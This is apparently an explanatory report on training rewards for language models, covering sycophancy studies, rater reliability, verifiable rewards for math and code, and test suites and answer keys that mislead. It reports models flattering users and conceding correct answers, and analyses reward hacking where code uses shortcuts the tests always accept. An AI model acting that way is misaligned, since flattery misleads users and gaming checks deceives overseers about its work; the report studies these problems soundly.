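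The warning came from OpenAI's expert testers, experienced model designers who talk to each new model before launch. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more worried about tone and style. OpenAI weighed this vague complaint from a few experts against favourable user data and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong. The testers probably noticed the problem because they knew how the model was supposed to behave, which ordinary users have no reason to know.

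OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy to its release process, give hands-on testing more weight, and block a launch over bad behaviour even when the A/B results look good. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight users' long-term satisfaction heavily.

### Ratings come before the consequences

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that they plan to resign tomorrow. One reply congratulates them on their courage, and another asks how long their savings would last. The user can tell at once which reply is nicer to read. They may find out months later which was better advice, but nobody will then ask them to revise their rating. In Lang's example of the hidden error message, showing the rater more of what the assistant did might have helped. That wouldn't solve the problem here, because the consequences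 haven't happened yet when the user rates the reply.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, measured how people rated flattering replies and some of the ways those replies affected them. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where Reddit users had judged them to be in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. In a third experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a model set up to be sycophantic or not. The table gives the estimated effect of sycophancy in points on a seven-point scale.

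| Participant's answer | Imagined conflict, tone of reply varied | Imagined conflict, supposed author varied | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would return for similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willing to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants rated the sycophantic replies higher and were less willing to repair the relationship after reading them. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received critical replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received sycophantic ones.

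A warm, human-like tone made no clear difference to how much the replies changed people's judgement. Endorsement in neutral, machine-like language had a similar effect, so a tester who looks for gushing language could miss sycophancy. Participants often called the sycophantic models "objective" or "fair".

The preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), had already reported the higher ratings. The journal version adds the experiment on whether it matters who participants think wrote a reply. They rated a reply higher when they thought a person had written it, but sycophancy affected their judgement just as much when they thought an AI had.

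The experiments measured intentions right after the exchange and didn't check whether people later made amends. They also compared endorsement only with disapproval, not with a neutral reply. In the live chats, some participants may have been in the right, in which case endorsement was good advice. The imagined conflicts are better evidence on this point because other people had already judged the behaviour to be wrong.

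The results also raise doubt about OpenAI's plan to reward long-term satisfaction. Participants were more willing to return to the sycophantic model and more convinced that they had been right. Someone who never apologises to a friend, and never learns that they should have, may stay satisfied with the chatbot for years. If a developer measures satisfaction by how often people come back, it could still end up rewarding flattery.

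### How far ratings favour agreement

Researchers had doubts about ratings well before the GPT-4o update. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when a user challenged its answers with "Are you sure?"

"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" looked for a cause of sycophancy in 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected from crowdworkers. GPT-4 described how the two replies in each comparison differed on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected the crowdworker's choice. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors, but no feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. The crowdworkers also favoured truthful replies,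 so their ratings encouraged sycophancy in some ways and discouraged it in others.

A harder test used 266 common misconceptions. Each sycophantic reply agreed with a misconception and was the most persuasive of 4,096 attempts. The reward model behind Claude 2 scored these replies above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction also explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time.

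Crowdworkers also tended to choose the correction that came with an explanation, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were judging answers to someone else's question, so they weren't being flattered, and they had no internet access. Their mistakes therefore probably came mostly from not knowing the answer.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes when biased ratings make a model more sycophantic. The effect depends on the reward and on how often the starting model agrees with false beliefs. The simplest case is one where all agreeing replies have one score and all corrections another. If raters then prefer agreement to correction 55% of the time, and the penalty for drifting from the starting model is weak (a β of 0.1), a model that starts by agreeing 20% of the time ends up agreeing about 65% of the time, while one that starts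 at 1% ends at about 7%. A slight bias in the ratings therefore increases sycophancy most on questions where the starting model already gave mixed answers.

Raters can also favour agreement in most pairs without making the model more sycophantic, if nearly all of them reject it in a few. Suppose agreeing replies win 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 2% of the time in the tenth, where the agreeing reply endorses something outrageous. Scores in the Bradley-Terry formula depend on the logarithm of the odds, and on that scale the one heavy loss outweighs the nine narrow wins. Agreeing replies then score slightly lower on average, and light training reduces sycophancy.

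Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's wrong guess or a user's challenge to the model's answer. For each one, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that didn't, and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. Choosing the top-scoring reply from larger and larger sets made sycophancy more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. The reward models therefore scored correction above agreement on most prompts, but a model trained on their scores would still learn to confirm many users' mistakes.

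### Confident answers hide mistakes

Raters can approve of a false answer even when it doesn't flatter anyone. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers score 900 summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Another group marked whether each text contained any of ten kinds of error. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source lowered it much less.

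Carelessness alone doesn't explain the raters' mistakes. When the researchers included an answer to a different question, raters scored it below the other answer more than 97% of the time. But they also rated these answers as less factual, although the facts in them were no more likely to be wrong. The raters seem to have formed an overall impression of each answer and let it influence their other judgements.

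In a second experiment, hidden instructions made the models write either confidently or cautiously. To estimate the truth, the researchers checked 300 outputs for each kind of error themselves. Crowdworkers missed many factual errors, especially in confident text. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer. The cautious answers tended to be shorter and make fewer claims that could be wrong.

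Hosking and colleagues found a correlation of 0.68 between perceived confidence and overall quality. This could mean that raters reward confidence, or that good answers sound confident. They also found that Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same level of rated quality. They treat this as preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

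These models date from 2023, but people still have trouble resisting confident answers. In 2025, Recchia's participants had this trouble with GPT-4's long answers. A reward model trained on such judgements would penalise a model for saying "I'm not sure" when that is the most accurate answer.

### Whether raters would make the same choice again

These ratings would be less useful if people's choices changed from one day to the next. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) describes a test of this in which people judged pairs of replies to their own past ChatGPT queries. Only one reply in each pair drew on stored memories about the person. Three days later, ten participants judged the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

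| First choice | Preferred the same reply again | Share |
|---|---|---|
| "Much better" | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| "Slightly better" | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

With only 29 repeats, the true rate for slight preferences could be anywhere from about 41% to 74%, so the difference between strong and slight preferences may be due to chance. Participants could also answer "about the same", and a change to that answer counts as a mismatch even though it isn't a reversal.

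If we ignore ties and assume that each person has a settled preference but sometimes departs from it at random, a 68% match means that any one choice reflects that preference about 80% of the time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). Even a reward model that perfectly captured everyone's settled preferences would then predict only about 80% of their individual choices. This noise averages out, unlike a bias towards agreement or confidence. The researchers dealt with it by training and testing their reward model only on strong preferences.

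The participants also didn't always want an answer tailored to them. When the model was instructed to use personal context wherever possible, they preferred the reply without memories in 49.3% of pairs and the personalised one in 34.6%. Language models acting as judges chose the personalised reply much more often. People can therefore reject some attempts to please them, and using an AI judge instead would have hidden this preference.

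### How paid raters work

Developers also pay people to judge replies. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes hundreds of OpenAI contractors who read real users' conversations with ChatGPT. For each task, a contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and criticises several replies. Written guides explain what to look for, and according to one, replies should be helpful, accurate and "appropriately warm". Internal documents show contractors training ChatGPT to be less sycophantic.

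Summarising the request first probably helps, because a contractor who has misunderstood it is likely to misjudge the replies. But some requests depend on things only the user knows. Contractors sometimes see a summary of the user's stored memories, and otherwise have to guess.

Written guides work only if raters have time to learn them. One person who rated Google's AI said they were given very little information and that the guidelines changed too fast to apply consistently, according to a *Guardian* article quoted in Slashdot's *How thousands of 'overworked, underpaid' humans train Google's AI to seem smart*.

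Some raters have AI make the judgements for them. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) draws on interviews with three contractors on OpenAI projects, which can involve more than ten thousand people. Two said that contractors had lost their jobs for using AI, and one of these two shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which supplies contractors, says it prohibits the practice and immediately removes anyone it catches.

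Contractors who use AI for this work are difficult to catch. Reviewers look for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously quick work. OpenAI bars its contractors from using AI detectors, which an internal document describes as unreliable. The ban on AI also covers Grammarly and translation tools. A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing replies at random or deliberately picking the worst.

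These accounts come from a handful of anonymous people, so they don't show how common either practice is. Random choices would do limited damage. If 80% of honest raters prefer reply A to reply B and a tenth of all raters choose at random, A's share falls to 77% (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5). If that tenth always chooses B, A still gets 72%. Ratings copied from a chatbot could be worse, because contractors who use the same few chatbots would copy the same mistakes.

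### Whether instructed raters differ from users

The evidence about users may not apply to paid raters, who have instructions and are judging replies to somebody else. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that separating the rater from the user helps, because a user who believes something false may reward a reply for sharing the belief, and an independent rater is less likely to hold it. They didn't test this.

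*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on the question. The researchers used a language model to grade how strongly the replies in three collections of human comparisons agreed with the user. The model also judged whether the user's claim was valid, since agreeing with a valid claim isn't sycophancy.

HH-RLHF contains choices by crowdworkers whom Anthropic asked to judge replies as if they had written the requests themselves. Chatbot Arena contains votes by users of a public website, and Community Alignment contains choices by annotators in five countries, for a project on differences in values. The table shows how often people chose the more agreeable reply minus how often they chose the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

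| Kind of claim by the user | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested moral or interpersonal claims | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low-stakes claims | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High-stakes claims | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

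Overall, the crowdworkers favoured agreement slightly more than the users did, which counts against the developer's reply. But for invalid moral or interpersonal claims, users strongly favoured the more agreeable response, while crowdworkers barely did and the Community Alignment annotators leaned slightly the other way. As the stakes rose, users favoured agreement more and crowdworkers favoured it less. So being paid to judge may make people more careful about agreement where it can do the most harm.

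Some of the figures for Community Alignment are low because the two replies were equally agreeable in 69.8% of its pairs. Among the remaining pairs, people chose the more agreeable reply about 52% of the time, compared with 59% in each of the other two collections. The bias toward agreeable replies is still smaller in Community Alignment, but by less than the table suggests.

The three groups also judged different replies to different requests, and Chatbot Arena usually pairs replies from two different models. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think how people were asked could explain part of the contrast, but the data can't separate this from the other differences. A fair test would have users and instructed raters judge the same replies.

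Instructions help most with faults that raters can recognise. Most contractors could probably follow an instruction to mark down empty praise. But they can't learn from a guide whether an unfamiliar medical claim is true, and Sharma's crowdworkers became less reliable on that kind of question. On questions about suicide or self-harm, where qualified psychiatrists disagree, the guide's writers also have to decide whose view of a good reply raters should follow. And careful raters have little influence if the developer gives more weight to users' clicks, as OpenAI seems to have done in April 2025.

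Training with AI judges that use written criteria can also encourage sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked values likely to have this effect, such as supportiveness and empathy, and trained a small model against rubrics that emphasised them. It wrongly agreed with users about 3 percentage points more often than a model trained on rubrics that suppressed them.

Sycophancy can also increase after training. Across 14 models, placing a user profile directly before the user's question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points. Raters who see only the question and the replies would not be able to tell that a reply had been changed to fit the profile. OpenAI's contractors sometimes see the user's stored memories, so they might notice.

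## Mathematical reasoning: where automatic checks work better than comparisons

A chatbot user may miss a calculation error in a confident reply, but a program that has the right answer can reliably detect a wrong one. Many math problems have known answers, so developers can train models on them without asking people which solution looks better. They can do the same for much of programming, using test suites to check the code.

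### How checking the final answer trains reasoning

The developer has the model write several solutions to a problem. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. Training then makes the solutions that scored above the group's average more likely, including all their reasoning, and makes the others less likely.

*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* describes a common version of this method, called GRPO, with eight attempts at each problem. Suppose two of the eight are right, so the average reward is 0.25. GRPO subtracts this average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so each right attempt counts for +1.73 and each wrong one for −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem, so the problems can't be far too easy or too hard.

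Training rewards correct final answers, and nobody judges the reasoning that led to them. If the model gets more answers right when it checks its work, training makes checking more common, even if no developer thought to ask for it.

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, was an early success. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* cites it as a key example of how training on verifiable problems can improve leading models at a reasonable cost. Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, attribute the greatest advances in reasoning and tool use to verifiable rewards. By September 2026, training with these rewards had become the usual way to teach models to reason.

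AI systems now solve problems whose solutions few people could judge. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) note in *TheoPhysEval* that AI agents have solved important open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. Developers use more than verifiable rewards to build such systems, so these results don't measure the effect of the reward alone.

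Developers came to favor verifiable rewards over ratings on these tasks partly because they cost less, and partly because a polished wrong answer scores 0 even if people would have liked it. Developers can therefore train against a check that accepts only correct answers for much longer before the score stops reflecting quality. The runs in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* didn't even use the penalty that keeps a policy close to its starting point, although their rewards came from AI judges rather than exact checks.

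Comparisons have another disadvantage, which would remain even if the raters never made a mistake.

### What a perfect rater's comparisons leave out

Suppose a model can solve problems quickly or carefully. It can't identify hard problems in advance, so it has to use the same strategy on all of them. The table shows how good its solutions to three problems would be.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Total |
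|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick strategy | 10 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Careful strategy | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |

The careful strategy is better overall, by 27 to 20, but a perfect rater prefers the quick solution on the first two problems and the careful one only on the third. If the reward model treats the three comparisons as equal evidence about the strategies, the Bradley-Terry formula gives the quick strategy a score 0.69 points higher, and training makes the model adopt it.

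Suppose the careful solutions were worth only 5 each. Their total would be 15, so the quick strategy would be better, but the rater would make the same three choices. No training method that uses only those choices can pick the right strategy in both cases. Additional perfect raters wouldn't help, since they would all choose the same way.

An automatic check with a pass mark of 6 would rank the two strategies correctly in both cases. The quick strategy passes twice in each case, while the careful one passes three times in the first and never in the second. A pass on one problem counts as much as a pass on another, so the developer can add up the passes.

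Zhao and colleagues prove that comparisons can fail in this way for any model and any training method. They treat a language model as a set of strategies learned before RLHF or similar training. Such training only changes which strategy the model uses for which question. They assume a perfect rater who will compare any two strategies' answers to any question as often as the developer likes.

Another assumption is that there are far more possible questions than strategies, and more than the model can tell apart, so it can't learn the ideal strategy for each question. Then for every training method, there is some goal on which the trained model does much worse than the best model training could have produced. The ratio between their performances grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of strategies, so quadrupling the number of strategies doubles this lower bound.

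The proof adapts results from voting theory, with questions as the voters and strategies as the candidates. The careful strategy is a compromise candidate that every voter likes almost as much as their favourite. Ranked voting can pass over such a candidate because the ballots don't record how small the difference is.

The theorem describes the worst case but not how often real goals resemble it. It also can't be used to predict how much a particular model loses, because nobody knows how to count a real model's strategies.

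Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, reach a related conclusion with a shorter proof. Two developers might agree on which answer to every prompt is better, while one cares more about a medical question and the other about a question of style. They would give identical comparisons, so any method of training on those comparisons would produce the same model for both. If one candidate model is better on the medical question and the other on style, one developer gets the wrong model. This problem is separate from the disagreements among psychiatrists, because the developers agree on every answer.

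### Whether raters' inconsistency can fill the gap

Real raters waver, and how much they waver can show how large a difference is. If raters followed the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, 73% of them would prefer a solution worth 10 to one worth 9, and almost all would prefer one worth 9 to one worth 0. On the formula's scale, the quick strategy scores 1 point higher on each of the first two problems and 9 points lower on the third. That puts it 7 points behind overall, which matches the difference between the totals of 20 and 27.

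To use this method, a developer needs many ratings of the same pair, and Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets usually contain only one. The method also assumes that raters' choices vary more when less is at stake, which often isn't true. Nearly everyone would prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice, so the formula would score these two improvements about equally.

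Zhao and colleagues prove a second theorem for raters whose choices depend on the ratio between two answers' values instead of the difference. These raters choose between answers worth 10 and 9 just as they would between answers worth 0.10 and 0.09, so you can't tell from their choices which question matters more. The worst-case ratio then grows at least in proportion to the number of strategies, not just its square root.

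### Why ratings can discourage backtracking

Reasoning models often stop partway through a solution to reconsider an earlier step, which researchers call backtracking. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Pro, a Google model, classify the backtracking in DeepSeek-R1's answers to mathematics and logic problems, and found that the vast majority of it served no purpose.

One argument for backtracking is that a model can't reliably tell when it has made a mistake and can only be more or less cautious in general. Backtracking makes most solutions slightly longer but corrects a few, much like a careful strategy that loses a point on each of two problems and gains nine on a third.

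Training on a reasoning model's solutions also seems to make a model more robust. Zhao and colleagues compared a small model with a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. When they inserted the word "not" at random into each model's reasoning, the original's accuracy fell substantially, while the trained version's hardly changed.

One experiment tested whether raters would discourage backtracking, using 50 questions and two correct answers to each, only one of which backtracked. Gemini 2.0 Pro acted as the rater and preferred the direct answer in a substantial majority of pairs, whether it was given standard rating instructions or simply asked which answer was better.

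No people took part in the test, so it is weak evidence about human raters. Both answers in every pair were also correct, so the test covered problems like the first two in the table but not the third. When only the solution that backtracks reaches the right answer, a rater who can tell it is right will prefer it. Lay raters often can't tell which answer to a hard problem is right, and may choose the tidier solution. Expert ratings would probably discourage backtracking less than lay ratings, though experts would still choose the tidier solution whenever both were right.

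Developers could tell raters not to mark down backtracking, but only if the developers already know it helps. Zhao and colleagues would prefer a method that can discover useful habits nobody has thought of. They also suggest asking raters to declare a tie unless one answer is much better. In the example, the first two problems would then be ties and the careful strategy would win. Declaring ties works only where small differences in quality don't matter.

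### Asking raters how much better an answer is

The more general remedy is to add some cardinal feedback, which records how much better one answer is than another. Zhao and colleagues cite a result from voting theory that a few scores are enough to keep the worst-case ratio below a fixed limit. The number needed grows with the square of the logarithm of the number of strategies, so going from 16 strategies to 256 would require only four times as many scores. Raters could provide this information by flagging especially poor answers, such as the quick solution to the third problem.

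The theory assumes that the scores are accurate, but the lawyers who rated documents of known quality were much less reliable with a rubric than with comparisons. Whitfill and Slocum try to avoid this problem by showing raters both answers and asking how much they would pay to replace the worse one with the better one. They chose money because people are used to it, and because $5 is worth five times as much as $1, while a rating of 5 isn't necessarily five times as good as a rating of 1.

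They collected more than 25,000 of these judgements from five raters, on pairs of replies from Chatbot Arena and Anthropic's HH-RLHF. Raters divided a fixed budget between improvements, but no one actually paid anything. Some raters name larger sums than others, so the researchers divided each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation. Raters reported that naming an amount took roughly 6% to 10% longer than only choosing between the replies.

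In one pair with a high value (6.34), someone asked about common data structures in computing. One reply explained several, and the other was a spreadsheet error message. In a pair with a low value (0.13), both replies correctly explained the term "nuclear family", but one was more formal and informative. An ordinary comparison would have recorded one win for each pair.

Whitfill and Slocum then adapted direct preference optimisation to learn from the amounts. Their version trains the model to favour the preferred reply by a margin that matches the amount the rater named.

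Their first experiment closely resembles the example of the quick and careful strategies. Two models differed in their answers to just three prompts, so raters could judge each pair of answers and also say which model they preferred overall. The researchers then checked which model each training method would favour. When a rater had no overall preference, they counted either choice as correct. In 401 trials, the method that used amounts chose correctly 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for comparisons alone. The methods disagreed in only 48 trials, in which the method that used amounts was correct 44 times and comparisons alone 16 times.

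In a second experiment, an existing reward model replaced the raters and supplied exact values. The model trained on these values improved about 50% more than the one trained on comparisons. After 2,000 training steps, it had already surpassed the other model's final result, which took more than 14,000 steps. Human raters are less consistent than a reward model, so this is a best case.

The third experiment used the human judgements to train a model with 7 billion parameters.

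| Measure | Trained on comparisons | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured the reply that raters preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, counting pairs in proportion to the amount named | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, only pairs that differed in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| The same, only pairs that differed in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

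Training on amounts shifted the model's successes from style to substance, as intended, but hardly increased their number. Whitfill and Slocum correctly report almost 55% more wins on Arena-Hard, but the model still lost about 94% of the time. Another AI model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, classified pairs by whether they differed in substance.

Cardinal feedback addresses the loss of information that Zhao and colleagues describe, but it doesn't reduce the need for expertise, because raters can only quantify differences they notice.

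### Code that passes tests but that maintainers would reject

A test suite doesn't lose information in this way, but it checks only what its writers thought to test. Fuller tests caught bugs that raters missed when checking code by hand, though maintainers, the people responsible for a software project, notice many faults that the tests don't cover.

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, compared automatic tests with human review in *Research Update* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects, and 38% of its attempts passed the tests that human programmers had written for those tasks. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of the attempts in detail and found that none was ready to be merged into the project.

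Only four of the reviewed attempts passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. The reviewers estimated that fixing each one would take 26 minutes on average, while the original tasks had taken people 1.3 hours. Both projects have unusually high standards, so more of the code might have been acceptable elsewhere.

In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, by five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of those.

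This low figure shows how much maintainers' decisions vary, so METR measured the models against 68% instead of 100%. On that scale, about half of the AI changes that passed the tests were still unacceptable, and the models' average score was 24 percentage points lower than on the tests. Maintainers rejected some changes for poor style, but others broke unrelated code or didn't fix the problem. The comparison was somewhat unfair to the models because they had only one attempt, while a human contributor can usually respond to a reviewer's comments. The newest model in the study was from 2025.

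Some benchmarks now turn software maintainers' standards into checks. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks that more than 20 maintainers built for Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. Each task took over 40 hours to build. The maintainers listed the faults that would make them reject a change, and a solution with any of those faults scores zero. In June 2026, the best model scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the hardest 50 tasks, though stronger models have come out since.

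Tests of behaviour can miss one of the faults. The task was to write a function for printing warnings and use it throughout a project. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning but printed the remaining lines directly to the error output. The program behaved correctly, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings elsewhere, each long warning would be split between two places.

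Lu and colleagues check what they can with programs. For example, they run the model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where those tests should fail. A language model judges readability and style, so those parts of the score can be wrong in the same ways as other rubric rewards.

Approval by maintainers isn't proof of quality either. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examines changes that coding agents made to speed up programs. Of 30 changes that projects had merged, 18 delivered the improvement, while nine made no significant difference or made the program slower. In 17 of 28 cases, the tests submitted with the change also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the change worked. Although a program's speed is easy to measure, the people who approved these changes often seem to have relied on the description. A good reward for code probably needs to combine measurements of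 the program's behavior with a maintainer's view of its implementation.

### Checks that reject correct answers

Automatic checks can also be too strict. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), physicists reviewed answers that automatic graders had marked wrong. In one problem about a rope around three balls, a model gave the tension as P/(3√6), while the answer key had √6P/18. The two are equal, but the grader gave the model no credit.

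In the three benchmarks that drew on published exercises, the physicists reviewed 152 questions that GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to have got wrong every time, and found only four real mistakes by the model. The other apparent errors came from wrong answer keys, badly posed questions or graders that marked correct answers as wrong. On the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark written by experts, the model's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after the physicists removed the flawed questions and Ansari and colleagues regraded the rest.

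Developers who used such a check as a reward would repeat its errors thousands of times. Rejecting P/(3√6) might only teach a model to write its answers in a certain form. A wrong answer key does more harm, but only if some of the model's attempts match it. If every attempt fails, none scores above the group's average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

### How much error training can tolerate

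*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* summarises an earlier study in which the same team trained models to write code and reversed some of the test results at random. With up to 20% of results reversed, the models' scores stayed within about one point of those from error-free training.

An automatic check can provide a useful reward even when some of its verdicts are wrong. If it gives the wrong verdict 20% of the time, a correct program earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one earns 0.2. The reward still favours correct programs, though by less than if the check made no errors, and training on more attempts can make up for the smaller gap.

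The newer study tested the errors that AI judges make in practice. Its tasks came from medicine, law and finance, where a judge marks each answer against a rubric, so it doesn't measure errors in checks of mathematics or code. The researchers trained small Qwen3 models with up to twelve judges and had three leading models grade the results. The judges that agreed most with those three didn't always produce the best models. On one set of medical questions, a model trained with Gemma 4 26B as the judge scored 0.45, nearly as high as the 0.46 with Grok 4.20, a much more expensive judge. Grading 1,000 tasks cost $0.45 with Gemma and $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6, one of the three reference models.

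Some judges made models worse. LFM2 24B, which agreed least with the reference models, left the smallest Qwen3 model well below its starting score. A Qwen3 model that judged its own answers also ended up worse than it started, although it agreed moderately well with the reference models. The researchers ran most combinations only once, so small differences between judges may be due to chance.

The results are less informative about errors in one consistent direction. Suppose 5% of a model's programs are correct, 15% use a shortcut that the tests always accept, and 80% fail. The tests therefore accept about 16% of the wrong programs. Correct programs and shortcuts both earn a reward of 1, so training makes both more common without favouring either. Under the formula for the ideal policy in the section on fiction, with a weak penalty (β = 0.1), almost every program would pass the tests, but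 only 25% would be correct.

If the tests instead accepted 16% of wrong programs at random, no type of wrong program would earn more than 0.16 on average. By the same formula, more than 99% of programs would then be correct. A developer who knew only this 16% rate couldn't tell which outcome to expect.

The AI judges in the study surely had some consistent biases, so its results are mildly reassuring about ordinary biases. But the researchers say they didn't run a dedicated test of whether models learn to exploit such biases. They also acknowledge that the three reference models may share biases with the judges, in which case exploiting a bias would look like improvement. In the medical studies described under legal drafting, physicians' criteria and judges without the rubric both showed a decline that didn't appear in the rubric score. It therefore seems safe to tolerate random errors in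 a reward, but not errors that a model can learn to cause.

### When the model is right and the experts are wrong

Answer keys depend on the experts who write them, and the best models now sometimes outperform them. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics. Each has an answer that a program can check, and a typical problem would take a leading expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, which could search the literature and run its own programs, solved 49 of them at an average cost of under $3 each. Without web access, it solved 46.

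The researchers initially thought GPT-6 Astra had failed several more problems. When they consulted the experts who had supplied those problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions. In every case, the model's answer matched the corrected answer. The one remaining failure was on a problem that no model solved and whose solution depends partly on a loose reading of the question.

If the original answers had been used as a training reward, they would have penalised correct work. Comparisons by the same experts would have been no safer, because an expert who has made a subtle error may prefer the solution that repeats it. The experts found their mistakes by rechecking specific calculations after a disagreement. Rechecking in this way can't reveal an error that the expert and the model both made, because nobody has a reason to look again when the answers match.

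Machine-checked proofs avoid the problem because they don't need an answer key. A mathematician or a model writes the proof in a formal language such as Lean, and a program checks that every step follows from the ones before. OpenAI released a proof of this kind with its Navier–Stokes solution. Nobody has to rate the proof for correctness, even if it is long and few people could follow it. People still need to check that the formal statement says what they meant, but the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

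Mathematicians want more than correctness. In September 2026, 25 Fields Medalists published a statement, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems but argued that solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. They also said that the race to solve famous problems as a benchmark was harming their subject. On this view, even a perfect proof checker is an imperfect reward, because it gives the same score to a proof that explains why a theorem is true and to one that no reader can learn anything from.

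A developer who wanted to reward proofs for how well they explain a result would need people's judgements again. Mathematicians could compare two proofs that a program had already checked, so they could not reward a false one by mistake. They would still need the expertise to follow both, and they might disagree about which was more illuminating. Chandra and colleagues describe similar disagreement in physics, where researchers broadly share a sense of which problems are interesting but are far from a consensus. In their experience, AI agents asked to propose new problems concentrate on details that a physicist might find dull.
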